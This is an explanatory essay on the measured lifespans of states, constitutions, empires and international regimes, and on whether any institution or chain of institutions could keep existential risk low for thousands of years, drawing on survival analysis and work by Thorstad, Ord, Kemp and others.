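# How long states, constitutions and international regimes last, and whether any could keep existential risk low for millennia

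## What counts as an institution lasting, and how it is measured

Political institutions are the rules and organisations through which people govern themselves and deal with their neighbours: states, constitutions, treaties and the bodies that carry treaties out. Political scientists, lawyers and historians have long studied how they last and what ends them, mostly to understand coups, revolutions and democracy. More recently, philosophers who write about the far future have turned to the same evidence. Some of them hope that humanity will reach a state of lasting safety, which seems to require institutions that outlive every existing government.

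Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Parts of this definition are unsettled. For example, Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether a catastrophe should count as existential because of what humanity later turns out to have lost, or because of how its prospects looked at the time. The answer has little bearing on the durability of institutions.

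The time of perils is the hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. The phrase comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, quoted in Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023). Sagan imagined many planets on which a species discovers how to destroy itself, and thought the survivors would be those that "place limits on what may and what must not be done". Someone has to enforce such limits. Carl Shulman, quoted in the EA Forum's entry on the subject, gives seven reasons to expect the risk to fall within a few centuries. Most are technical, such as space settlements and cheap pathogen detection. One political reason is that advanced technology could make policies so stable that the same AI police systems enforce treaties against war with weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. Thorstad, a philosopher and a sceptic, asks whether anyone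 can seriously imagine that today's institutions "will stand or spawn descendants millions of years hence".

We can use history to learn something about how institutions last over centuries, but not to test a claim about millions of years. Even for centuries, we first have to decide what counts as lasting.

### One state, many constitutions

France since 1789 shows how much a measured lifespan depends on that decision. A state is a political authority that controls a territory and the people in it, and that other states treat as independent. By this test, most people would say that a single French state has existed since long before the Revolution. But Germany occupied much of the country in 1940, and someone applying the test strictly could say that one French state ended then and another began in 1944. Someone who identified a state by the basis of its authority might instead date the current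 one from 1789. CFJA's *Histoire constitutionnelle francaise* (2018), a law course, ties the French contrast between old and new regime to a new kind of legitimacy, resting entirely on the nation.

Constitutions are easier to date if only written texts count. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton 2006) counts a document as a constitution if it meets any one of three conditions: the country calls it a constitution (or its "fundamental" or "basic" law), the text declares itself the highest law, or it changes the basic pattern of authority by setting up or suspending an executive or a legislature. The paper leaves out the looser "little c" constitution of election laws, court rulings and habits because it has no exact boundary. Under this definition, a constitution lasts from its entry into force until it is suspended or formally replaced.

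France has had many constitutions by any such count. Zarka (2023), in *Constitutions de la France*, discusses sixteen texts from 1791 to 1958 and notes that the number varies by author, depending on whether one includes constitutions that France never applied and drafts that it never adopted. The country's Constitutional Council counts fifteen, leaving out the law of 10 July 1940, by which parliament handed power to Marshal Pétain. The Universitat de Barcelona's *Constituciones Francesas* also lists fifteen, but it includes the 1940 law and omits the provisional law of November 1945.

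The lifespan of a single constitution can also be hard to measure. The French constitution of 1793 never took effect, so its lifespan could be counted as zero or as the two years until its successor. The royal charter of 1814 lapsed when Napoleon came back from exile in 1815, then returned with the king a few months later and lasted until 1830. It could be counted as one constitution with an interruption or as two separate ones.

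*Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) defines a ruling regime as the set of rules essential for selecting political leaders and maintaining them in power. Where the written rules differ from those followed in practice, it uses the latter. A regime can therefore span several constitutions. Napoleon ruled under those of 1799, 1802 and 1804, so three of the French texts cover what could reasonably be called a single ruling regime. A regime can also outlast its leader. When assassins killed Egypt's president Anwar Sadat, Hosni Mubarak, a member of Sadat's inner circle, took over and the same group went on ruling by the same rules. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) counts this as one continuous regime.

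Even specialists who define regimes in nearly the same way disagree about when one ends and the next begins. Geddes and colleagues count Iran from 1925 to the Shah's flight in 1979 as one regime. Djuve and colleagues split the same period into three, at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953, because they judge that the elected prime minister held real power before the coup and that the Shah ruled personally after it. Regimes will therefore look shorter-lived in their data than in Geddes and colleagues' data.

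The effect can be large. Geddes and colleagues found that using changes of leader as a stand-in for changes of regime underestimates the stability of autocracies by about half, while counting an autocracy as lasting until democracy arrives overestimates its survival by 100%. The choice of measure also affects conclusions about causes. One well-known study found that economic crises do not make democracy more likely, but it concluded that they do not destabilise dictatorships. It had measured unbroken stretches of autocracy, which do not end when one dictatorship replaces another.

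A constitution can also be replaced gradually, because enough amendment amounts to a new constitution, and countries do not label that point consistently. France had amended its present constitution twenty-five times by March 2024, according to La Documentation française's *Constitution française du 4 octobre 1958* (2024). Elkins and colleagues note that South Korea completely overhauled its constitution with each of its six republics, each time by formally amending the old one. Other countries make small changes and announce a new constitution. The United States has kept one text since 1787, but *American Reconstitution*, a study of how Americans have revised their federal and state constitutions, argues that the country has had several constitutional regimes under that text. On this view, a constitution is defined by its core commitments, so the abolition of slavery, the Social Security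 Act of 1935 and the Supreme Court's rejection of school segregation each helped to end one constitution and begin another.

Parts of a country's law can also outlive its constitution. The Declaration of the Rights of Man of August 1789 opened France's 1791 constitution, which lasted less than a year in practice, and the preamble of the 1958 constitution expressly refers to it. The French Civil Code of 1804 has outlasted every constitution from 1802 to 1946.

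Between states, the corresponding unit is the international regime, meaning the rules, treaties and organisations through which states govern an issue together. *Structural causes and regime consequences* (Krasner, 1982) gave the standard academic definition, which adds shared principles and norms and requires the parties' expectations to converge on them. A treaty is therefore usually only part of an international regime. The regime can weaken while the treaty stays in force, or continue under a new treaty.

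Which of these ways of counting to use depends on the purpose. For existential risk, the sensible unit is whatever provides the protection. If a ban on some weapon depends on the goodwill of the rulers of three countries, what matters is how long their regimes last, and the lifespans of the states hardly matter. If the ban has become part of ordinary law and administrative routine, as the Civil Code did, it might survive several revolutions.

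### Measuring how long things last

Once researchers agree on what counts as an institution's beginning and end, they can use survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last, including cases that have not yet ended. Doctors use it for patients and engineers for machine parts. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance that an institution ends in a given period if it has survived until then. Few people die at 105, for example, because few live that long, but the hazard at that age is very high. Hazards can also rise and then fall. I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009) gives the example of Norwegian couples, whose risk of divorce is low in the first year or two, peaks around the sixth and then declines.

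The survival curve contains the same information in another form. It plots the share of a group that reaches each age. It starts at 100%, never rises, and falls more steeply when the hazard is higher.

People usually want a single number instead of a curve, and the choice of number matters a lot. The Constitutional Council lists fifteen French constitutions. If each is counted as lasting until the next one on the list, which ignores the complications of 1793 and 1815, fourteen have ended, over 167 years. Their mean lifespan is about twelve years, but their median, the age that half of them reached, is a little under four. Most were very short-lived, and the mean is higher mainly because the constitutional laws of 1875 lasted so long.

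The fifteenth constitution is still in force, and in December 2026 it is 68 years old. Its age is known but its lifespan is not, which statisticians call censoring. The mean of twelve years leaves it out, and so omits the longest-lived or second-longest-lived case on the list. Treating it as if it ended this year raises the mean to nearly sixteen years, which is still too low, since it presumably has some time left. The better method is to count it as something that could have ended in each of its 68 years and did not. To draw a survival curve, statisticians divide the number of endings at each age by the number of cases still under observation at that age, and a surviving case leaves the calculation after its known age. If the hazard is the same at every age, it can be estimated by dividing total endings by total years. France's constitutions have lasted 235 years in total with fourteen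 endings, which gives a hazard of about 6% a year and an expected life of about seventeen years.

A constant hazard is also the easiest case to project forward. Write h for the hazard per year. An institution gets through one year with a probability of roughly 1 − h, through two with that number squared, and so on. With the year cut into ever smaller pieces this becomes

S(t) = exp(−ht),

where S(t) is the probability of surviving for t years. The mean lifespan is 1/h and the median is about 0.69 times the mean.

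If a type of institution has a mean life of 200 years, h is 0.005, or half a percent a year. The chance of surviving a century is then exp(−0.5), about 61%, and the chance of surviving a millennium is exp(−5), about 0.7%. The risk is fairly small over a human lifetime, but it compounds. To have a nine-in-ten chance of lasting a thousand years, an institution would need a mean life of about 9,500 years.

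### What age says about the future

Whether real hazards are constant is an empirical question, and the answer determines whether an institution's age helps predict how much longer it will last. Under a constant hazard, it does not. If a new institution can expect to last 200 years, one that has already stood for 900 can expect another 200 as well.

If the hazard rises with age, older institutions are more likely to fail soon, as with people and car engines. Elkins and colleagues suggest that constitutions might behave this way because their provisions drift further out of step with the society they govern. They also suggest that the hazard could fall, because a constitution may gain stature with time and become so enmeshed in a country's politics and culture that few people think of replacing it. In that case, an institution's age is good evidence that it will last much longer, and projecting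 a constant hazard would greatly underestimate how long the oldest institutions will last.

The hazard may fall with age in the French list. At a steady 6% a year, only about 2% of constitutions would reach the age of 65, and two of the fifteen have done so. Fifteen cases from one country can't settle much, though, and even in far larger collections, a group's hazard can fall with age without any member becoming safer.

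If half of all institutions are flimsy, with a constant hazard and a mean life of 50 years, and half are sturdy, with a constant hazard and a mean life of 350, the average life is again 200 years. The flimsy ones tend to fail first, so the survivors are increasingly the sturdy ones, and the hazard for the whole group drops from about 1.1% a year at the start towards 0.3%. Only 44% of this group survive a century, compared with 61% of the uniform group, but 2.9% survive a millennium, about four times as many. We can therefore infer rather little from an average lifespan about the extreme tail, which is the part that matters for existential risk. A falling hazard in the data also doesn't show that a new institution will become sturdier if people keep it going for the first few decades, because it may be one of the flimsy ones, whose hazard stays constant.

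### Surviving and still doing the job

All of these measures track whether an institution exists, but an institution can exist without doing what its founders set it up to do. Elkins and colleagues chose their definition of a constitution's lifespan because it is clear. They considered using the date at which a text stops having any practical effect, but nobody had a way to measure that for every country since 1789. Under their definition, Mexico's constitution of 1917 and Chile's of 1980, both examples they give, each count as a single long-lived constitution. Mexico's did not match the country's actual politics until the 1940s, and it did not deliver political competition until amendments in the 1990s. Chile's wrote the authoritarian practices of General Pinochet's government into law, then stayed in force, with significant amendments, through the return to democracy.

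Scholars of international regimes also distinguish between whether a regime lasts and whether it works. Levy, Young and Zürn (1996) wrote their survey of the field for a project on what happens to environmental agreements after governments sign them, and how far implementation decides whether they work. A treaty has a lifespan even if every party ignores it, but an institution meant to prevent human extinction has no value in the years when it does nothing.

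A job can also outlast the institution that did it. It then matters how long the gap is between the end of one protective institution and the time its successor starts working. Djuve and colleagues record similar gaps for governments as interregnums, periods in which no ruling body effectively controls policy in most of a country. Wallachia, now part of Romania, had an interregnum of about three months in 1848, and Egypt had one of about two years from 1803.

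A chain of institutions, each with a mean life of 200 years as in the earlier example, would see about five endings in a millennium. If every ending left a dangerous gap, the chance of a thousand years of unbroken protection would again be 0.7%. If nine endings in ten led to a smooth handover, the rate of dangerous endings would be a tenth as high, and the chance would be 61%. This calculation assumes that each institution works for as long as it exists, and that a smooth handover is no less likely during the wars and revolutions that tend to bring institutions down.

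## How low existential risk would have to stay, and for how long

The time of perils matters to philosophers mainly because of what Thorstad calls the astronomical value thesis. This is the claim that the best available ways of reducing existential risk today have astronomical value, because so much could follow if humanity survives. In *High risk, low reward*, he works out how short the dangerous period and how low the later risk would have to be for the thesis to hold.

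Thorstad begins with a case in which every century has the same value v and the same existential risk r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. He sets r at 20%, in line with the estimates he wants to test. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction. At 20%, the expected value of the future is only four times the value of one century. Removing all of this century's risk would add the value of one more century, because every later century would still carry a 20% risk.

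Thorstad then supposes that the risk stays at 20% for N centuries and drops to a lower level, R, in every century after that. Someone cuts this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. Nearly all of the benefit comes from the better chance of reaching the safe period:

0.02 × 0.8^(N − 1) × v(1 − R)/R

The 0.02 is the added chance of surviving this century, the next factor is the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries, and the last is the value of the safe future. With two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.01%, the product is 0.02 × 0.8 × 9,999, or 160 centuries. Thorstad's results for other cases, shown below, are in centuries of human life at its present value and include a term of at most a tenth of a century for the dangerous period itself.

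| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

(One sentence in the paper pairs the figure of 160 with a later risk of 0.1%, but the formula gives 16.)

The values fall quickly from left to right because few civilisations would survive a long dangerous period. At 20% a century, the chance of surviving twenty centuries is about 1%, and the chance of surviving fifty is about 1 in 70,000. Thorstad concludes that the thesis needs both a short dangerous period and a very low later risk. If the period approaches fifty centuries, or the later risk is even 1%, he finds it very hard to see how any change to the model could make the thesis hold. Even a value of 160 centuries may not sound astronomical, but he allows that it could be if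 later centuries are worth more than ours, for example because more people live in them.

A risk of 0.01% a century is about what Ord estimates for natural risks alone, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, contrasts this figure with Ord's estimate of one in six for all risks together. On Ord's estimate of natural risk, keeping the total at 0.01% would leave no room for human-made risk unless people also reduced the natural risks.

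The risk would also have to stay low for a very long time. The figure of 160 depends on a future that lasts about a million years on average. If the safe period ended after 10,000 years and the risk went back to 20%, the same action would be worth less than two centuries. Even 10,000 years of safety, which would be extraordinary in politics, is therefore a modest requirement by the standards of the thesis. Some versions of the thesis need far more. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) considers a scenario in which humanity lives on Earth for another billion years. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk would have to stay below about two in a million per century.

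### Existential security

Ord thinks humanity should aim for existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". *What is existential security*, a collection of passages from his book *The Precipice*, distinguishes preserving humanity's potential, by dealing with the immediate dangers, from protecting it, by setting up lasting safeguards, including against dangers that nobody has foreseen.

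Existential risk has to stay low because it accumulates. If the risk r is the same in every century, the chance of surviving 100 centuries is (1 − r)^100. That is 37% at a risk of 1% a century, 90% at 0.1% and 99% at 0.01%. These per-century risks are easy to confuse with yearly ones. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, put the chance of extinction at 0.1% a year. According to *Extinction risk and longtermism*, that gives humanity about a 90% chance of surviving one century and less than 1 chance in 22,000 of surviving 100.

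Ord suggests a risk that keeps falling, since at a constant 1% a century humanity would last only another 100 centuries on average. If the risk fell by a tenth each century, from 1% to 0.9% to 0.81% and so on, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. Over the first 100 centuries, the total risk would be about the same as at a constant 0.1% a century. The risk per century would take about 44 centuries to fall to 0.01%. A constant risk could also be enough if it were extremely small. *What is existential security* gives the example of 1 in 100 trillion a year, which adds up to about 1% over a trillion years.

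Ord compares existential risk to a budget that humanity must share among all its generations. For a 90% chance of surviving 100 centuries, the total risk can be only about 10%, so a single century at 10% would leave none for the other 99. Thorstad treats keeping risk low as a problem of coordination between generations. Each generation bears only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, people tend to be impatient, and no generation can do much to monitor or punish later ones. In his example, humanity aims for a risk of one in a million per century, but the present generation runs a risk of one in ten. At least 100,000 later generations would have to cut their own risk to zero to make up for it.

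### One institution, or a chain of them

Suppose a generation leaves its descendants a single institution that keeps existential risk low, and that the protection is lost permanently if the institution ends. With a constant hazard h per year, a 90% chance of lasting 10,000 years requires exp(−10,000h) = 0.9, so h must be about 0.0000105, or 1 in 95,000 a year. The institution's mean lifespan would then be about 95,000 years, while writing is only a little over 5,000 years old. An institution with a mean lifespan of 200 years has a hazard about 475 times the required level.

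The yearly hazard can vary, but the sum over the 10,000 years can't exceed about 10.5%. An institution that started with a hazard of 0.5% a year would reach that total in its first 21 years, and would have to be practically indestructible from then on.

Fortunately, one unbroken institution isn't the only option. The earlier chain of institutions counted any dangerous gap as a failure, but humanity could survive a gap if a successor took over soon enough, as the United Nations took over from the League of Nations. We can get a feel for how soon is soon enough from a simple model. The numbers are invented for illustration, and the model assumes that:

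- each institution lasts 200 years, and a gap of fixed length follows it;
- existential risk is 0.01% per century while an institution stands and 10% per century during a gap;
- a single institution at a time holds down every existential risk, and each successor works as well as the last from its first day;
- gaps are no more likely to come in dangerous times than in calm ones.

If institutions last an average of 200 years, with 20-year gaps between them, 10,000 years contain about 45 gaps. Assuming a risk of 10% per century without institutions, each gap carries a risk of about 2%, and humanity's chance of surviving them all is about 40%. With 2-year gaps, there are about 50, each with a risk of 0.2%, and the chance is about 90%. With no institutions at all, it would be less than 1 in 30,000. The risk while institutions stand makes little difference to the results for 20-year and 2-year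 gaps. It also matters little whether every institution lasts exactly 200 years or their lifespans vary randomly around that average.

Humanity's chance of survival depends mostly on the share of time it spends unprotected, which has to be about 1% or less for the chance to be 90%. If institutions lasted 1,000 years, the gaps between them could be nearly ten years long, but if they lasted 50 years, the gaps would have to be shorter than six months. Halving the gaps therefore reduces the unprotected share about as much as doubling the lifespans.

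A backup would also help a lot. Suppose there are two chains of institutions, each with 20-year gaps, and either is enough to keep the risk low. If their gaps are independent, humanity is unprotected less than 1% of the time, and its chance of surviving 10,000 years rises from 40% to about 91%. The gaps might not be independent, though, because one war could bring down both chains.

### If institutions fail in a crisis

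The model's last assumption, that gaps in protection come at random, is its weakest, because people are most likely to use dangerous weapons during the wars and revolutions that bring institutions down. Suppose the 10% risk per century is an average, and all of it comes from crises that take up a tenth of the time. Unprotected humanity would then face a 1% risk per year during a crisis. If gaps come at random, the results don't change. But if half of the 2-year gaps fall in crises, the chance of surviving 10,000 years drops from 90% to about 60%, and if all of them do, it drops to about 36%.

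With 20-year gaps that all fall in crises, the chance is about 1 in 9,000. Institutions are then in place 91% of the time, but nearly all of the danger comes in the other 9%. A crisis could also make the gaps longer, since governments at war may lack the time and trust to set up a replacement.

A fall in risk could also cause an institution to end. States might let a ban lapse because the weapon it covers has become obsolete, in which case the lapse does no harm. So we can learn more about the protection an institution gives from why it ended than from how long it lasted.

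### Permanent policing and one-time fixes

All of these figures assume that the danger returns as soon as the institution is gone. That is plausible for a weapon that people still know how to build, but some risks might not come back. The EA Forum contributor Pablo quotes seven reasons Shulman gives for expecting the risk to fall, and they differ a lot in how much continuing enforcement they require.

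Several protections would require people to maintain their equipment and skills, but would not require an authority that could make everyone else obey. Shulman expects wealth and technology to make people immune to natural disasters, and advanced technology to protect neutral countries from nuclear winter. Cheap local production would let small supply chains regrow after a disruption, and a self-sufficient space settlement would survive a disaster on Earth whatever happened to Earth's governments.

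His defence against biological threats consists of cheap and ubiquitous detection, barriers and sterilisation. Once it exists, it might need no treaty, but it works only while people run it and keep it up to date.

The remaining two reasons involve permanent policing. In one, AI systems that share human goals block the ones that don't. The other is his idea of AI police systems that enforce treaties, which amounts to a very long-lived institution run by machines. According to Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, the AI systems in this kind of scenario must be powerful enough to solve the other existential risks and keep them solved indefinitely.

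Even incomplete one-time fixes make the job of institutions much easier. If technical measures cut the unprotected risk in the model from 10% per century to 1%, a chain of institutions with 20-year gaps would give humanity about a 90% chance of surviving 10,000 years. Shortening the gaps to two years while leaving the unprotected risk at 10% would help as much. Engineers who bury nuclear waste take a similar approach when they rely on rock rather than guards to keep it isolated.

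But a fix can create a new risk that needs policing. *High risk, low reward* gives the example of asteroid deflection. Full safety from large asteroids requires the ability to push them off course, and the same ability could be used to push one towards Earth. Thorstad notes that Ord and other leading pessimists oppose research on deflection because they expect mining and military uses to add more risk than the technology removes. If people developed it anyway, someone would have to control its use for as long as it existed.

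Ord also suggests that the number of new human-made risks may be limited, because technology may eventually reach a ceiling. Later generations would then discover no new dangers, and each lasting fix would reduce the number that remained. Any danger without a lasting fix would still need policing for as long as people knew how to cause it.

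## How long states and empires have lasted

The examples so far assumed that institutions last 200 years on average, which is close to what historical data suggest for premodern states and empires. Several researchers have studied whether the hazard stayed constant as states aged, and they disagree mainly about young states.

### Empires that seem not to age

The political scientist Rein Taagepera collected much of the early data. In articles published in 1978 and 1979, he estimated how much land large empires held at different dates between 3000 BC and AD 600, and drew a curve of each empire's growth and decline. The curves also show roughly when each empire began and ended.

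Samuel Arbesman's *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011) used those dates to study 41 empires (42 by some counts). Their lifespans averaged about 220 years and roughly followed an exponential distribution, the pattern produced when an empire's risk of ending is the same at every age. This implies a risk of about 0.45% a year.

Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, tested whether the lifespans of 168 empires from the last five thousand years fit an exponential curve, as they would if an empire's risk of ending stayed constant as it aged. He counts as an empire any political entity that can enforce its laws and in which one polity rules at least one other. The mean lifespan was 298 years and the median 210, close to the median of 207 that a constant risk would give with the same mean. The lifespans did not differ significantly from the exponential curve in a standard statistical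 test.

Ciliberti also points out that the standard deviation of the lifespans, a measure of their spread, is 310 years. This is close to the mean, and the two are equal in an exponential distribution, but the match depends heavily on Elam in Iran and the Pandyan dynasty in south India, which each lasted around 2,000 years. Without them the mean is 277 years, and his figures imply a standard deviation of only about 245. A hazard that rises with age would make the standard deviation smaller than the mean, although removing the two largest values from any sample shrinks its spread.

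The exponential curve fits the longest-lived empires well. With a mean of 298 years, about six empires in 168 should last a millennium, and the five longest-lived in Ciliberti's data all did. Other collections give similar averages. *Contact Inequality* (2020), a paper about how old an alien civilisation is likely to be at first contact, fits the same curve to past human civilisations with a mean of 336 years, though it says the sample is neither representative nor unbiased.

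### Evidence that states age

The ecologist Marten Scheffer and five colleagues reached a different conclusion in *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023). They used two databases, both much larger than Arbesman's.

The first is MOROS, which Luke Kemp, one of the five, compiled with an assistant. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) defines a state as a set of centralised institutions that impose rules on the people of a territory and extract resources from them by coercion. A state's start and end dates are roughly when historians say its form, function or sovereignty changed significantly. Where historians disagree, MOROS gives the earliest and latest credible dates. The full database covers more than 440 states up to 2021, but the survival analysis used 324 from between 2000 BC and AD 1800.

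The second is Seshat, a databank that archaeologists and historians maintain. The team took 291 polities from it. *Rise of the war machines*, a study of military technology based on Seshat, explains that a polity can be any independent political unit, from a self-governing village to an empire. Seshat's researchers choose small areas spread around the world, each about 100 kilometres across, and sample polities from them.

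Scheffer's team fitted several hazard patterns to the lifespans and compared them using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. A constant hazard predicted too many early endings. It would make very short lifespans the most common, but in both databases the most common was around 200 years (Wand 2024, *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*). The best fit was a "saturating risk" model, in which the hazard starts low, rises for about two centuries and then stays level.

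The risk that a state will end levels off as the state ages, so a few states can last for millennia. In humans, by contrast, the risk of dying doubles about every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), so almost nobody lives much past 100. Nothing in particular happens to a state at 200, and in the saturating model a 600-year-old state is at no greater risk than a 200-year-old one. Some popular accounts, such as Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), are therefore misleading.

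The result held up under some checks. In the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025), Kemp reports that the team used both early and late estimates of states' dates, and still found the rise when it left out dynasties, which tend to be short-lived. The team found a similar pattern in Europe, the Americas and China. However, Kemp's chapter on MOROS mentions an earlier study of 22 Chinese dynasties that found a power law, a distribution in which the hazard falls with age. Washington State University says Chinese dynasties had an upper limit of about 300 years, which would suggest that the hazard rises with age. Twenty-two dynasties are probably too few to show which is right.

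A state's chance of lasting a very long time depends heavily on how its hazard changes with age. Suppose two groups of states both have a mean life of 220 years. If the hazard in the first group is constant, about 1 state in 94 reaches its thousandth year. If the hazard in the second group rises steadily from zero to 0.76% a year over two centuries and then stays there (invented numbers that follow the saturating shape), only about 1 in 900 does. In both cases, the hazard is hundreds of times too high for a single institution to be likely to last 10,000 years.

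### Whether the data can settle it

Wand suggests that the young states in these databases look safe because the databases are missing many states that ended early. Some left too few remains for archaeologists to find. Historians may have classed others as revolts or revolutionary interludes, as could happen with the English Commonwealth, which lasted eleven years. Seshat's researchers also mostly recorded polities at 100-year intervals, so they could miss a state that began and ended between two dates.

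To see whether this could explain the pattern, he assumes that states have a constant hazard, λs, and that the chance of a state appearing in a database rises with the time t that it lasted, as 1 − exp(−λp t). The number of recorded states with a lifespan of t is then proportional to

exp(−λs t) × (1 − exp(−λp t)).

The first factor falls with t and the second rises, so their product peaks at an intermediate t, as the real data do. For MOROS, this model's AIC score is only 1.1 worse than the saturating model's, a negligible difference. For Seshat, the gap is slightly larger. Wand claims only that missing states could produce much the same curve, not that this refutes the ageing result.

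Recording states only once a century can by itself make short-lived states look much rarer than they were. If states have a constant hazard and a mean life of 200 years, 22% of them end within 50 years, but among those that exist on at least one recording date, only about 7% do. However, every state that lasts more than 100 years exists on at least one recording date, so the intervals can't explain why the hazard keeps rising during a state's second century. For Wand's argument to explain the whole rise, the databases must also be missing a good number of states that lasted between 100 and 200 years. That seems plausible for places without writing, but much less so for China.

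MOROS's rules for inclusion could have a similar effect. One of Kemp's criteria for a state is that its institutions could function without relying on the ruler's charisma. This is a sensible definition, but it excludes short-lived realms that fell apart when their conqueror died. Kemp also left out 30 polities because their dates or their status as states were too uncertain. They include Elam and Venice, two of the longest-lived in Ciliberti's data, so the database may be missing both short-lived and long-lived polities.

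Ciliberti's list includes some very short-lived empires, such as the Third Reich and Queen Zenobia's Palmyrene kingdom, and he finds no ageing. This is what we would expect if Wand is right, though the collections differ in other ways too. Of 41 empires with a mean life of 220 years, about eight would end within 50 years under a constant hazard, and about two under the rising hazard in the earlier example. In a collection this small, leaving out about six short-lived empires could therefore make a constant hazard look like a rising one.

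An empire's measured lifespan also depends on how its start and end are defined. Kemp notes that the Byzantine Empire could be said to have ended when it lost much of its land to the caliphates in the seventh century, when crusaders sacked Constantinople in 1204, or when the city fell in 1453. Counting from the division of the Roman Empire in 395, it lasted about 250, 809 or 1,058 years. In Ciliberti's data, Rome and Byzantium are one empire, but each Chinese dynasty is a separate one.

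As with the French constitutions, some of the events counted as endings were hardly that. MOROS puts the full collapse of a society in the same category as Rome's change from republic to empire, or a coup that gave China a new dynasty but left government institutions in place. Leaving out dynasties removes only some of these cases. Kemp hopes that later versions will separate collapse from a change of elite and use a stricter test, such as a prolonged loss of sovereignty.

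A more basic objection is that "state" is a modern idea that scholars project onto very different ancient societies. Kemp cites the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow as making this objection. He replies that critics usually rely on an outdated definition of the state as a monopoly on violence, and that his own is broad enough to cover both pharaonic Egypt and the modern United States. His definition seems right for deciding whether a state existed, but we can't use it to determine when one ended.

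Agreement between the two databases is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Kemp took some of the entries in MOROS from Seshat and others from Taagepera. If historians have systematically missed short-lived states, both databases will lack them.

So it is still an open question whether young states are safer. The rival accounts differ much less about old states. Arbesman's, Wand's and Scheffer's models all have a roughly constant underlying hazard after the first two centuries. If that is right, a state that has lasted 500 years has no better prospects than one that has lasted 200.

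### What could make states fragile

*The vulnerability of aging states* suggests four possible causes of ageing: environmental damage, growing complexity, growing inequality, and institutions that extract wealth for an elite. A survival analysis of start and end dates can't distinguish these causes from one another or from Wand's missing states.

Timothy Kohler, an archaeologist on the team, thinks people pay too much attention to outside causes of collapse. He calls droughts and catastrophes "just triggers that are effective, or not", depending on a society's internal condition. If he is right, a society should recover less well from shocks as its end approaches. Researchers can look for signs of "critical slowing down", the tendency of a system near a tipping point to return to normal more slowly after a disturbance. Slower recovery makes each year more like the last (higher autocorrelation)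 and usually makes the swings larger.

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, tested for this in the American Southwest between about AD 500 and 1300. Tree rings in timber from old settlements show the year people felled each tree, so the team could reconstruct building activity year by year. Construction boomed and then dwindled several times, alongside changes in settlement, pottery and architecture. In four of the five periods, autocorrelation rose as the period neared its end. A set of rises this strong would occur by chance in only about 0.4% of comparisons with randomised data.

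The exception was the last period, which ended when all the remaining farmers left the Four Corners region in the late 1200s. Its trends were erratic, and its end coincided with a strong climatic downturn. Bad weather explains the earlier endings much less well, because these societies had come through equally bad or worse years for maize without breaking down. Scheffer and colleagues also found little sign that people had stopped responding to growing conditions out of habit, since tree-felling increasingly tracked those conditions in most periods.

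This is some of the best evidence that internal fragility can build up before a breakdown. But the Pueblo communities were not states in the MOROS sense, and the number of felled trees is a very indirect measure of social stability. Every period in the study ended, so the study can't show how often the same warning signs appear in societies that carry on. According to Kemp's BBC article, there is similar evidence of slower recovery before population collapses among Europe's first farmers.

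For complexity, Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, propose a specific mechanism. They build on the archaeologist Joseph Tainter's idea that each further increase in a society's complexity brings smaller benefits, until the costs are greater. In their model, an empire's territory grows at a yearly rate of

r × (1 − exp(αt)),

where t is the number of years since the empire reached its largest size (negative before then), r sets the speed of expansion, and α is the rate at which the burden of administration grows. Growth slows as the burden builds up, reaches zero at the peak and then turns negative. They fit this curve to fourteen empires, mostly with Taagepera's data.

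The best-fitting α for the British Empire is about 7% a year, so the burden doubles every ten years. Roman and colleagues compare this with the growth of the Colonial Service, which went from about 1,000 officers overseas around 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954, or 5–7% a year. In Qing China, government spending grew by about 2% a year, which is also close to the fitted α.

These matches are suggestive, but they don't establish the cause. All fourteen empires were already known to have risen and fallen, so the model was never tested on one that stayed large. The team also smoothed out some abrupt losses that it considered implausible. One was the Portuguese Empire's loss of 90% of its area between 1820 and 1822, which was probably real, since Brazil became independent in 1822. Qing spending rose mainly because of rebellions, so the increase could have been a symptom of decline.

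Ciliberti's findings also suggest that gradual decline isn't universal. He measured an empire's size by the number of modern countries it covered. Empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew to their maximum size and stayed there until they ended. Only the longer-lived ones shrank noticeably before they ended. He suspects that rare outside events, such as a massive invasion or a climate crisis, bring down most large empires.

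James Bennett's paper *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* uses a computer simulation in which states end through internal breakdown or annexation by a neighbour. Each state's population grows until there are too few elite positions to go round, and the state then breaks down. The first states in fertile plains last about 500 years if their neighbours leave them alone. Their successors start with larger populations and last only about 200. In the main runs, 30% of states break down in this way and growing neighbours annex the rest. Competition within the elite could therefore produce a 200-year timescale, but the simulation assumes that mechanism and can't show that it operated in real states.

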